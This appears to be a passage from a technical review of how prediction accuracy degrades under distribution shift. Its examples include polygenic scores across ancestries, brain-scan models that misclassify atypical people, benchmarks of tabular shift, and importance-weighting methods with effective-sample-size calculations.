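Every row describes the same predictor and the same population. A correlation across bins mainly shows how smooth a trend is, and anyone can raise it by using larger bins. (The middle row uses the bin size from Wang, Lin and colleagues.)

Ding and colleagues calculated the average of −0.95 across 84 traits without binning, using expected accuracy computed directly from a model. Their figure therefore contains no noise from individual outcomes, and its match with the last row is a coincidence. Their −0.92 for measured height is the closer parallel because it comes from groups of real people.

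The 0.51% share is also weaker evidence against distance than it looks. If errors follow a bell curve, even someone who knew every person's expected squared error exactly could explain at most a third of the variation in realised squared errors. Under the same assumption, a share of 0.51% would result if expected squared error varied between people with a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean. The comparison with deprivation is better evidence against relying on distance, because individual noise lowers both percentages.

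Many decisions depend on the expected error. A clinic in the worked example could sensibly use the score for nearby patients and ignore it for the furthest, even though distance explains only 0.2% of the individual squared errors. But the clinic could not use distance to find the wrong predictions, because the furthest patient would have a larger error than the nearest only 54% of the time.

Noise doesn't explain the white blood cell results, however, because accuracy was close to zero even in groups of 278 people, at distances well short of the longest. The computed accuracy cannot show this kind of failure if a change in the variants' effects caused it, because the calculation assumes they are constant.

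### Why scores lose accuracy

In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) derived how much accuracy a score should lose between two populations. It loses accuracy partly because variant frequencies differ. A variant with frequency p and effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of the trait. If its frequency is 30% in the source and 5% in the target, it contributes 77% less in the target, even though its effect is the same.

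Another cause is linkage, the tendency of neighbouring variants to occur together. Most variants in a score are markers that sit near the variant that affects the trait. If the squared correlation between a marker and the causal variant is 0.8 in the source and 0.6 in the target, the marker explains 25% less of the variation in the target, because 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25.

Whether a difference in linkage causes covariate shift or conditional shift depends on what the analyst measures. If the analyst measured the causal variants, only the distribution of the inputs would differ between the populations, which is covariate shift. Measuring only the markers leads to conditional shift, because the same marker predicts a different average outcome in each population.

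Finally, the causal variants themselves may have different effects, or genes may account for a different share of the trait's variance. The approximate formula for the ratio of target accuracy to source accuracy combines all of these:

R²_target / R²_source ≈ (ρ² · h²_target / h²_source) × (Σₖ mₖ √(Hₖ,target / Hₖ,source) / Σₖ qₖ)² × Var(S_source) / Var(S_target)

- ρ is the correlation between the causal effects in the two populations, and h² is heritability, the share of the trait's variance that is genetic.
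- Hₖ is p(1 − p) for the k-th variant in the score.
- qₖ is the average squared correlation between that variant and nearby candidate causal variants in the source, and mₖ is the average product of the source and target correlations.
- Var(S) is the variance of the score.

If the two populations are identical, every factor equals 1. Setting only the first factor to 1 gives the loss that differences in frequency and linkage would cause by themselves.

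To test the formula, Wang, Guo and colleagues simulated traits with identical causal effects and heritability in every population. Scores trained on 313,284 Europeans still kept 91% of their accuracy in people of South Asian ancestry, 77% in East Asian ancestry and 46% in African ancestry. Accuracy can therefore halve without any difference in causal effects or heritability. Training on 100,000 people instead of 300,000 lowered accuracy in every group but left these ratios about the same, so training on more Europeans would not close the gap.

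The losses were greater for eight real traits and diseases, for which the scores kept 72%, 64% and 24% of their accuracy in the three groups. The table gives the average share of the loss that differences in frequency and linkage can explain, and results from two later studies. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to a much broader set of traits, with scores that use millions of variants. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026) applied it to smoking and drinking.

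| Target ancestry | Eight traits and diseases | Health, behavioural and social traits | Smoking and drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 37% | 25% | Not studied |
| East Asian | 57% | 33% | 67% |
| African | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| American (mostly Hispanic or Latino) | Not studied | Not studied | 56% |

The estimates agree closely for African ancestry but much less closely for East Asian ancestry. In the broad set of traits, most of the loss in Asian populations must have other causes, such as differences in effects or heritability. Scores for cognition and education did especially badly, keeping 12% of their accuracy in African ancestry and 15% in East Asian ancestry.

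These percentages can exceed 100%, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Alemu and colleagues got 142% for LDL cholesterol in people of African ancestry, meaning the formula predicted a larger loss than occurred. The formula also relies on a guess about which variants are causal.

Part of the loss may come from associations that were never causal. In an ordinary sample, a variant can be associated with a trait because families who carry it also share an environment. Comparisons within families avoid much of this problem. Alemu and colleagues compared standard scores with scores from within-family comparisons for 24 traits, and only one improvement survived correction for multiple tests. For body mass index in people of African ancestry, the standard score kept 5% of its European accuracy, while the within-family score kept 34%.

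A single variant can also keep accuracy from falling steadily with distance. In the study by Wang, Guo and colleagues, the LDL cholesterol score kept 58% of its accuracy in East Asian ancestry and 40% in African ancestry, but only 35% in South Asian ancestry, which is closer to the source. The cause was one variant with a large effect, which is about four times as common in African as in South Asian populations. Without that variant, the score kept 37% of its accuracy in South Asian ancestry, 30% in East Asian ancestry and 16% in African ancestry.

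### Smoking and drinking

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the decline with distance also holds for behaviour, which depends more on culture and circumstances than height does. Their scores came from earlier studies with up to 2.7 million participants. They tested the scores on 217,812 people in All of Us, a US research programme, grouped by distance into 20 bins of equal size.

For scores from European samples, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for whether someone had ever smoked regularly, and between −0.77 and −0.94 for the other four traits, which included the age at which people started smoking and the number of drinks per week. For whether someone had ever smoked regularly, the score from African samples gave a correlation of only −0.33. That score came from about 120,000 people, compared with 2.7 million for the European one, and accuracy can't fall much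 with distance if it is low to begin with.

These are correlations across bins, with more than 10,000 people in each bin for the main trait, so they don't mean that distance predicts an individual's error. Among people of European ancestry, the score explained 12.7% of the variation in regular smoking in the nearest tenth and 8.7% in the furthest. Averaged over the five traits, European scores kept 36% of their accuracy in people of American ancestry and 3.8% in people of African ancestry. They kept 22.5% in people of East Asian ancestry, but this average covers only regular smoking and drinks per week, because too few East Asian participants had data on the other three traits.

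Saunders and colleagues conclude that linkage is the biggest single cause of the lost accuracy, but their own check only partly supports this. Linkage differs less between populations in stretches of DNA that parents seldom reshuffle when passing them on, so variants from those stretches should transfer better. They did transfer better than variants from the most frequently reshuffled stretches, but they kept only 32% of their accuracy in people of American ancestry and 2.7% in people of African ancestry, which is no better than the full scores. This is hard to explain if linkage caused most of the loss.

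A natural response is to train on people closer to the target. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (Kamiza, Chikowore and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for predicting kidney function in Malawi. A score trained on 4,527 people in southern Africa did better than one trained on more than a million people of many ancestries. However, the better score explained just 0.11% of the variation (p = 0.037) and was the best of seven, so this is weak evidence that a small nearby sample can predict better than a large distant one.

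### Differences at the same distance

A polygenic score's accuracy can vary a great deal among people with almost the same ancestry. Mostafavi and colleagues studied 337,536 white British participants in UK Biobank and trained each score on a sample balanced across the groups they compared. The score for body mass index explained 1.4 times as much variation in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. The score for years of schooling explained twice as much variation in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. The score for diastolic blood pressure explained about 1.15 times as much variation in women as in men.

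The variants had larger effects in the groups with higher accuracy, while the genetic correlation between groups stayed close to 1, so the same variants apparently matter for everyone but matter more in some groups. Random variation in people's circumstances does not seem to fully explain the differences in accuracy. If some groups merely had more non-genetic variation, heritability should be lower where the trait varies more, and it was not. The schooling result is harder to interpret because education affects how deprived people are as adults, so sorting people by deprivation also partly sorts them by education.

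When the predictor leaves out age or deprivation, differences of this kind are conditional shift, and genetic distance does not reveal them. An analyst can still look for them without knowing which characteristic is the cause. *Beyond predictive R2* (2025) compares the relation between score and trait at different points in the trait's range, for example among unusually heavy and unusually light people. For 22 of 25 traits, the score's effect at one or more points differed from its average effect by a factor of at least 1.2. Simulated gene-environment interactions produced the same pattern. The method can identify traits whose scores should be used with extra caution, but it can't correct a new person's prediction, because their place in the range is unknown until someone measures the trait.

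## When the relation between inputs and outcome also changes

A conditionally atypical person, such as someone in whom a genetic variant has an unusual effect, gets the same prediction and deviation score as anyone else with the same inputs.

### Variables nobody recorded

Conditional shift can occur even if disease or behaviour works in exactly the same way everywhere. Let u be a variable that affects the outcome but is not among the predictor's inputs. Then

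p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) · p(u | x)

If the distribution of u among people with the same x differs between the source and the target, p(y | x) can change even though p(y | x, u) does not. Suppose a predictor estimates disease risk from a blood test (x), and nobody recorded who smokes (u). At every test result, 20% of people smoke in the source and 60% smoke in the target.

| Blood test | Risk, non-smokers | Risk, smokers | Average risk, source | Average risk, target |
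|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 14% | 22% |

A predictor that is perfectly calibrated in the source assigns a 3.6% risk to everyone with a normal blood test, but 6.8% of people with that result in the target fall ill. Recording smoking as an input would turn this into covariate shift. Recording age might do the same for the width of the heart's shadow. The blood tests may have identical distributions in both places, so comparing them would not reveal the difference in risk.

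A smoker with a normal blood test has a 10% risk, nearly three times the predicted 3.6%, even in the source population. An important omitted variable therefore makes some people conditionally atypical without any shift between populations. The prediction is still the best possible from the blood test alone.

The omitted variable can also be a fact about other people. Suppose a school with 100 places admits the applicants with the highest grades. The applicant ranked 100th gets in, but would have been rejected if one more student with higher grades had applied. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) proves that a model that compares each applicant's score with a fixed threshold cannot represent any admission rule with a limited number of places. In data from New York City high schools, the model's performance fell as the applicant pool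 became less like the one in the training data. The city's tool for families avoids this problem by simulating the schools' known rules on an assumed pool of applicants.

### Brain scans and people who defy the profile

Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, investigated which people predictions from brain scans fail for. They used functional MRI to measure connectivity between every pair of 268 brain regions, meaning how closely the activity of the two regions rises and falls together. From this they predicted whether a person had scored high or low on a cognitive test, leaving out people who scored within a third of a standard deviation of the norm. Their main sample was 129 people at Yale, with 16 test measures. They repeated the work with 163 people from a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA),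 and 664 from the Human Connectome Project, which recruited healthy people.

To classify one person at Yale, the researchers trained a model on the others, using equal numbers of high and low scorers. They kept the connections that correlated with the test score and added up the positively and negatively correlated ones separately. They then fitted a linear classifier to the two totals. They did this 100 times for each person, with a different training subset each time.

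With the best scanning condition for each measure, the models were right 68% of the time on average and beat chance on 14 of the 16 measures. Across all measures and conditions, they misclassified between 12% and 59% of participants. For most measures, they classified most people correctly in nearly every run and a minority wrongly in nearly every run. They tended to misclassify the same people whether those people had rested or performed a task in the scanner. They also misclassified similar sets of people on tests of similar abilities.

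The misclassified people's scores did not fit the typical profile of the sample. Among correctly classified people at Yale, those with more education tended to score higher (correlation 0.48). The models more often misclassified low scorers with a lot of education and high scorers with little. Age, race, overall cognitive ability and head movement during the scan showed similar patterns. Although the models had no information about race, they often classified high-scoring participants who did not identify as white as low scorers, and low-scoring white participants as high scorers.

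Greene and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned a stereotype of high and low scorers. In most cases, however, connectivity was still associated with the test score after they controlled for these characteristics, so the models had probably learned more than the stereotype.

The study found no consistent difference in connectivity between correctly classified and misclassified people, so as a group the misclassified people had ordinary inputs. But the comparison pooled high and low scorers, so opposite differences could have cancelled out, and a sample of 129 could easily miss small differences.

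The researchers then trained separate models on the correctly classified and misclassified people in one dataset and tested them on both groups in another. Each model worked on the matching group but did worse than chance on the opposite group. Inverting a model by swapping its two connectivity totals made it work on the opposite group. Average accuracy was 0.64 between the Yale and UCLA data and 0.76 between Yale and the Human Connectome Project.

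### Groups defined by the model's errors

Sorting people by whether a model was right can by itself make the relation between brain and score appear to run backwards in some of them, as it does in the inverted models. Suppose the relation is the same for everyone, but noise limits a model to being right 68% of the time. With two possible answers, reversing the model's answers for the 32% of people it got wrong makes all of them right. If a second model from another dataset gave the same answer as the first for 76% of these people, it would be wrong for that 76%, and inverting it would make it right for them.

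The figures of 0.64 and 0.76 are therefore good evidence that models from different datasets agree more often than chance, but weak evidence that some people have a reversed relation.

The evidence that the same people fail repeatedly has a similar weakness. A person's scan and score stay the same in all 100 runs, and the training sets overlap heavily, so even a model that had learned only noise would tend to repeat its mistakes. Greene and colleagues compared their results with runs on shuffled scores, where people's error rates averaged about 50%. But they reshuffled the scores for every run, which prevented anyone from being consistently wrong. Shuffling once and using those same scores in every run would have been fairer.

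Errors in the cognitive tests could also explain some of the failures. A person who slept badly before the test may have a score that is too low, and a model that correctly predicted their ability would be counted as wrong every time. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* used simulations and four large datasets to show that common levels of test unreliability can markedly limit the accuracy of this kind of prediction. Unreliable tests could also produce some of the link with education, because if educated people usually score high, an educated person's low score is more likely to be due to test error.

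Selecting data based on results can inflate accuracy considerably. *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (2021) re-examined a study that had reported 91% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 41% without the word and brain-region selections that the critics considered circular. According to the critique, choosing participants by how well a model predicts them can have the same effect.

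The groups in Greene and colleagues' work were also small. Some models for misclassified people were trained on only 18 participants, while *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* recommends samples in the thousands for replicable results. Models built separately for each group were more accurate than models built for everyone, but a clinic could not use them on a new patient because it would need to know the patient's score to tell which group the patient belonged to.

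### Later studies of the same problem

*Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis* (O'Neill, Pax and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 92 patients. Depending on the test, the models misclassified 32% to 38% of the patients in more than half the runs. Parents' socioeconomic status correlated with overall cognition (0.48) among correctly classified patients, but no correlation was detected among those who were often misclassified. Of the eight characteristics examined, only parents' socioeconomic status and time on antipsychotic medication were related to misclassification, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

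O'Neill and colleagues also inverted a model trained on correctly classified patients. Among misclassified patients, the correlation between predicted and actual scores for fluid cognition, which covers reasoning and working memory, changed from −0.62 to 0.62. Reversing the sign of the predictions always reverses the sign of the correlation, so this result adds no evidence of a reversed relation.

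A larger study supports the broader finding that prediction errors depend on a person's characteristics. *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined predictions of more than 100 behavioural measures in groups of 4,278, 432 and 784 people. Head movement, head shape and size, and sex or gender were consistently related to the errors for multiple measures. Some of these characteristics can affect the scan, so the errors need not come from a different relation between brain and behaviour.

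In *Individual variability in neural representations of mind-wandering*, researchers scanned a few people many times, without selecting them by outcome, and trained a model for each person to predict when their mind was wandering. When they tested each model on the other people, only half the pairings of model and person gave significant predictions. This is more direct evidence that the relation between brain activity and mind-wandering differs between people, although a real but weak relation can also fail to reach significance.

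The choice of accuracy measure can change which group a model seems to fail. *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models* compared Black and white participants on 20 behavioural measures that could be predicted from brain connectivity. Predictions correlated better with outcomes among Black participants for 15 of the measures, but squared error was also larger among Black participants for 18. Correlation and squared error can rank the groups differently if the outcome varies more in one group.

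Despite failing for some individuals, Greene and colleagues' models beat chance across datasets when everyone was included. Some of the same researchers make this point in the title of a later paper, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues' *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data* (2024).

### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

When some target outcomes are available, an analyst can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from a changed relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the source and target only on inputs that occur in both. They define a shared distribution of inputs:

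p_shared(x) ∝ p_source(x) · p_target(x) / (p_source(x) + p_target(x))

This is high where both densities are high and zero where either is zero. Let r_source(x) and r_target(x) be the predictor's expected loss at x under each population's relation. The increase in average loss, R_target(f) − R_source(f), is then the sum of three terms:

- **Harder but familiar inputs:** E_shared[r_source(X)] − E_source[r_source(X)]
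- **A changed relation:** E_shared[r_target(X) − r_source(X)]
- **Inputs that are rare or unseen in the source:** E_target[r_target(X)] − E_shared[r_target(X)]

Suppose a hospital trained a model on young and middle-aged patients, and a second hospital uses it on patients of all ages.

| Age group | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error rate, source | Error rate, target |
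|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Middle-aged | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Old | 0% | 30% | 0% | Unknown | 40% |

The average error rate is 14% in the source and 27% in the target. To divide up the increase of 13 percentage points:

1. Apply the source error rates to the shared distribution. The average is 15%, so harder but familiar inputs account for 1 point.
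2. Keep the shared distribution but use the target error rates. The average rises to 20%, so the changed relation accounts for 5 points.
3. Move from the shared distribution to the actual target patients. The average rises to 27%, so the remaining 7 points come mainly from old patients.

If harder but familiar inputs cause most of the drop in performance, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky suggest reweighting the source data. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, an analyst may need new labelled data from the target, or additional inputs that make the relation stable again. For unfamiliar inputs, they suggest collecting data on the missing groups. Their motivating example is a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. An analyst could use the three terms to decide whether to reweight the West Virginia data or collect new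 data in Maryland, and whom to survey.

The analyst calculates the weights with a classifier like the one in the classifier test. With equal sample sizes, the weight for a source case is proportional to the probability that its inputs came from the target. This probability can't exceed 1, whereas the density ratio reached nearly 3,000 in the earlier example with two bell curves. The method needs enough labelled target cases to measure errors, but far fewer than training a new model would need.

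The result depends partly on how the analyst defines the shared distribution. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky also consider a definition that takes the smaller of the two densities at each input. In the hospital example, this changes the three terms from 1, 5 and 7 points to 1.7, 5.7 and 5.6, so the term for the changed relation becomes the largest. They report that the choice made little difference to their conclusions in practice.

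The last term combines two kinds of failure, which is a more serious limitation for atypical individuals. The model may have extrapolated badly from a relation that also holds for old patients, or old patients may follow a different relation. The source data contain no old patients for comparison, so the method attributes the whole loss to the inputs.

A large term for the changed relation also doesn't prove that a better model exists, because outcomes may be harder to predict in the target. An analyst can check by comparing the transferred model with the best model trained on the target. If their error rates are 30% and 20%, the transferred model makes 50% more errors than the best one.

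### How often the relation changes

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data from the US census and traffic records, built using both methods. In five older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, a model trained on the largest group made few unnecessary errors on the smallest, so these benchmarks contain little harmful conditional shift.

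WhyShift, which mostly compares places, gave a different result. Liu and colleagues examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In their results, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, although their introduction gives the share as 80%. The table shows seven pairs that they chose to cover a wide range.

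| Prediction task | Source and target | Accuracy lost, points | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
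| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the shift from younger to older Californians by changing the mix of ages, because they found few natural examples dominated by covariate shift. They suspect that missing variables explain the other results. The same age, education and job can correspond to a different income in Puerto Rico than elsewhere, because census records leave out the local economy. They expect conditional shift to be less common with images, since a photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to label it.

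An analyst who has outcome data from the target population can also look for the people most affected. Liu and colleagues fitted one income model to Californians and another to Puerto Ricans, weighted both towards shared inputs, and looked for people for whom the two models' predictions differed. The predictions differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. These people are not necessarily unusual in either place, so a deviation score may not flag them.

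Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached a different result with 15 tasks from health, education, finance and public policy. Tuned decision-tree models lost between 1.25 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found that the loss correlated with how much the outcome's frequency changed (0.71), but had no clear relation to their measures of covariate or conditional shift. They tentatively suggest that covariate shift causes most of the remaining loss.

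These findings don't necessarily conflict, because an outcome's frequency can change for several reasons. In the smoking example, if half the people in each population have a high test result, the disease rate is 8.8% in the source and 14.4% in the target. Gardner and colleagues' measure would detect this change, but its cause is a changed relation between the test and the disease. The two benchmarks also divide people differently. WhyShift mostly compares places, while many TableShift tasks compare groups such as patients with different types of insurance.

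Both benchmarks over-represent harmful shifts. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap in accuracy, and the 87.2% covers only pairs with large losses, so neither figure measures how often conditional shift occurs when a predictor moves to a new population.

TableShift and WhyShift also differ on whether a model that does better on the source will do better on the target. Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across TableShift's tasks and models. In the five WhyShift examples dominated by conditional shift, source accuracy explained only 4% to 51% of the variation in target accuracy between models, compared with 75% and 84% in the two dominated by covariate shift. Part of this difference arises because TableShift pooled its tasks. Easy tasks tend to have high accuracy in both populations, which raises the correlation even if source accuracy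 predicts target accuracy poorly within each task.

Newer work suggests that a little information about the target helps most when the relation has changed. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 7,650 source-target pairs of US states. The study used a language model to convert each census record into a list of numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers. For public health insurance, further training on 32 labelled target cases improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. Adding a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia raised the average score by another 1.4 points, perhaps because it supplied some information missing from the census records.

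*TabMF* (2026) reports that a learned measure of distance between datasets can rank shifts by severity. On nine TableShift tasks, the distance between source and target had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published loss of accuracy. Nine tasks is a small sample, and ranking whole datasets doesn't show which people the predictor will fail for.

### Using covariate shift to bound conditional shift

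Inputs may help to predict the size of a conditional shift, even though they can't reveal one on their own. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this with data from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments. The data covered 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. Jin and colleagues used the full results from one site, but only participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and income, from a second. They predicted the result at the second site and compared it with the actual one.

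Standard 95% prediction intervals that ignored differences between sites contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. Adjusting for participants' characteristics did not solve the problem, and for some hypotheses it made coverage worse because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Jin and colleagues, that such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites in welfare-to-work experiments.

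They then measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations:

- **Covariate shift:** for each characteristic, divide the difference in means between the sites by the source standard deviation. Square these values, average them and take the square root.
- **Conditional shift:** take the change in the average result that the characteristics do not explain, and divide it by the source standard deviation of the unexplained part.

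On these scales, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift. An analyst can therefore use the covariate shift, which is observable, as an approximate upper limit on the conditional shift. Suppose two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in average age and 0.1 in average income. The covariate shift is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2) = 0.22. If the unexplained part of the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the target average is the adjusted estimate plus or minus 2.2 points. Such intervals reached the intended 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift.

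Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, unrelated influences make some kinds of people slightly more common at one site and others slightly less common. These influences affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, so a large difference between sites in the recorded ones suggests a large difference in the unrecorded ones. The conditional shift tends to be smaller than the covariate shift because the unexplained part of the outcome also contains random variation that these influences do not change.

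This is compatible with the WhyShift results because a conditional shift that is small in standardised terms can still cause most of the loss in performance. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1, the inputs explain 10% of that variance, and both shifts equal 0.2 standard deviations on their own scales. The covariate shift then moves the outcome's average by 0.2 × √0.1 = 0.06, while the conditional shift moves it by 0.2 × √0.9 = 0.19.

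The limit is plausible only when sites differ in many small, accidental ways. Jin and colleagues warn that it may fail if one study recruits university students and another recruits middle-aged people. The laboratories in their data were trying to run identical experiments, and one of the two projects had invited laboratories where the original findings were expected to hold. A hospital that adopts a model developed elsewhere may differ from the source in its patients, equipment and treatment all at once.

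The method also predicts averages for whole sites, so it can't bound one person's error from the distance between their inputs and the source mean. For the conditionally atypical person at x = 0 in the running example, that bound would wrongly be zero.

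## Reweighting the source data, and why it breaks down under large shifts

When only the input distribution has changed, the source data still show the right relation between inputs and outcome, but they contain people in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each source case w(x) times, where w is the density ratio.

To derive it, let r(x) be the predictor's expected loss at x, which is the same in both populations under covariate shift. Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) gives

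R_target(f) = ∫ p_target(x) · r(x) dx = ∫ p_source(x) · w(x) · r(x) dx = E_source[w(X) · ℓ(Y, f(X))]

The division requires overlap. With n source cases, the analyst then chooses the f that minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

This uses inputs from both populations but outcomes only from the source.

Suppose the target inputs in the running example follow N(3,1). The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. For this target, the covariance of x and x² is 6, so the slope is 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6, and the best line is y = 1.6x − 0.8, compared with y = x + 0.1 for the source. At x = 4, the new line predicts 5.6, which is correct, while the old one predicts 4.1. Averaged over the target, the squared bias falls from 1.19 to 0.02. But the new line is worse at x = 0, where it predicts −0.8 and the true average is 0.

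These figures hold for unlimited data and a known density ratio, which here is w(x) = exp(3x − 4.5). The ratio is about 0.01 at x = 0, 90 at x = 3 and 1,800 at x = 4.

### Estimating the weights

In practice the analyst has to estimate w from two samples of inputs. Most methods estimate this density ratio directly, because dividing two separately estimated densities turns a small error in a small denominator into a large error in the ratio.

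| Method | What it takes in | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier odds | Inputs labelled "source" or "target" | Weights explode when the classifier is nearly certain |
| Kernel mean matching | Both sets of inputs and a kernel | Leaves differences that the kernel barely registers |
| Direct ratio fitting | Both sets of inputs and a family of candidate ratios | Unstable, or too low, where the ratio is large |

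Classifier odds reuse the classifier from the classifier test. If c(x) is its probability that x came from the target, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, so the weights depend heavily on small differences between probabilities near 1. If the two samples don't overlap, logistic regression can always improve its fit by making its slope steeper, and the estimated ratio goes to infinity. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with bell curves centred at m and −m, for which the true slope is only 2m.

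More data helps surprisingly little when the two distributions are far apart, a gap that *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls a "density chasm". In a one-dimensional test, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, even though the classifier had the correct form.

Kernel mean matching weights each source case without using a classifier, choosing the weights to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample. Its standard guarantee assumes that the ratio never exceeds some bound B, and the number of source cases it requires grows with B². Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that the same guarantee holds for a simpler procedure that fits the outcome on source data and averages the fitted values over the target. The standard theory therefore doesn't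 explain why kernel mean matching often works better in practice.

Direct ratio fitting looks for the function s that minimises

½ · (average of s(x)² over the source) − (average of s(x) over the target)

In expectation, this equals half the squared distance between s and the true ratio w, minus a constant, so the analyst can minimise that distance without knowing w. For suitable families of s, this only requires solving a set of linear equations. Large ratios cause trouble here too. *A multivariate adaptation of direct kernel estimator of density ratio* (2023) describes a related estimator with a built-in upper limit, which can't reproduce ratios above that limit.

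Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the error in a weighted estimate of target loss into two parts. One is bias from using the wrong density ratio, which collecting more source outcomes does not reduce. The other is random variation in the weighted average, which can be large even when the analyst knows the ratio exactly.

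### Effective sample size

A few huge weights leave an average depending on a few cases. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

A hundred equally weighted cases have an effective sample size of 100, while four cases with weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 1.06.

Suppose the source inputs follow N(0,1) and the target inputs follow N(δ,1). The ratio of target to source density is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), and its average over the source is 1. The average of w² over the source equals the average of w over the target, which is exp(δ²). The effective sample size is therefore about n · exp(−δ²).

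| Difference in means, δ | Effective cases out of 10,000 | Source cases needed for 100 effective ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,679 | 272 |
| 2 | 183 | 5,460 |
| 3 | 1 | 810,000 |

At δ = 3, half of the target lies above x = 3, where a source sample of 10,000 has only about 13 people.

An analyst who calculated n_eff from an actual sample at δ = 3 would usually get about 40 instead of 1. The average of w² depends mostly on source cases near x = 6, and 10,000 draws from N(0,1) almost never include one. The calculated n_eff is therefore highest when the sample contains none of the most important cases.

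This affects a straight-line fit less than the table suggests. By a rough calculation, a weighted line fitted to a typical sample of 10,000 source cases has an average squared error of about 0.15 on the N(3,1) target, on top of the noise, compared with 1.19 for the unweighted line. The weighted line gets its slope from source cases between about 2 and 4 and extends it over the rest of the target, where the true curve bends only gently. With 100 source cases, the weighted line has only about four effective cases and does worse than the unweighted line, with an error of about 2 compared with 1.3.

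### Small shifts in many inputs

Suppose there are d independent inputs, and the target mean of each differs from the source mean by δ standard deviations. The ratios multiply, so the effective sample size is about n · exp(−dδ²). A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one input reduces 10,000 cases to 9,139 effective ones, a small loss. The same shift in 100 inputs reduces them to about 1, as does a shift of 3 standard deviations in a single input. If the inputs are correlated but their covariances are the same in both populations, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means replaces dδ².

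The one-dimensional example is also easier because a line has only two coefficients to estimate. A linear model with 100 inputs has 101, and 40 effective cases can't determine them.

Repeated measurements have the same effect. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for sequences and shows that the average squared density ratio grows exponentially with sequence length when the steps are independent. Two clinics whose patients differ slightly at every visit can therefore have almost no usable overlap between complete patient histories.

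Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect these calculations to prediction error. They prove that adding an input can never increase the effective share of the sample, n_eff/n, in the large-sample limit. They also adapt an earlier bound on the gap between a model's target loss and its weighted training loss. The bound is proportional to

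1/√(n_eff/n) · (complexity of the model / n)^(3/8)

ignoring a logarithmic factor. At δ = 3, the bound is 90 times looser than without a shift, and making up for that would take about 160,000 times as many source cases. It is only an upper limit, though, so a loose bound does not prove that the error is large.

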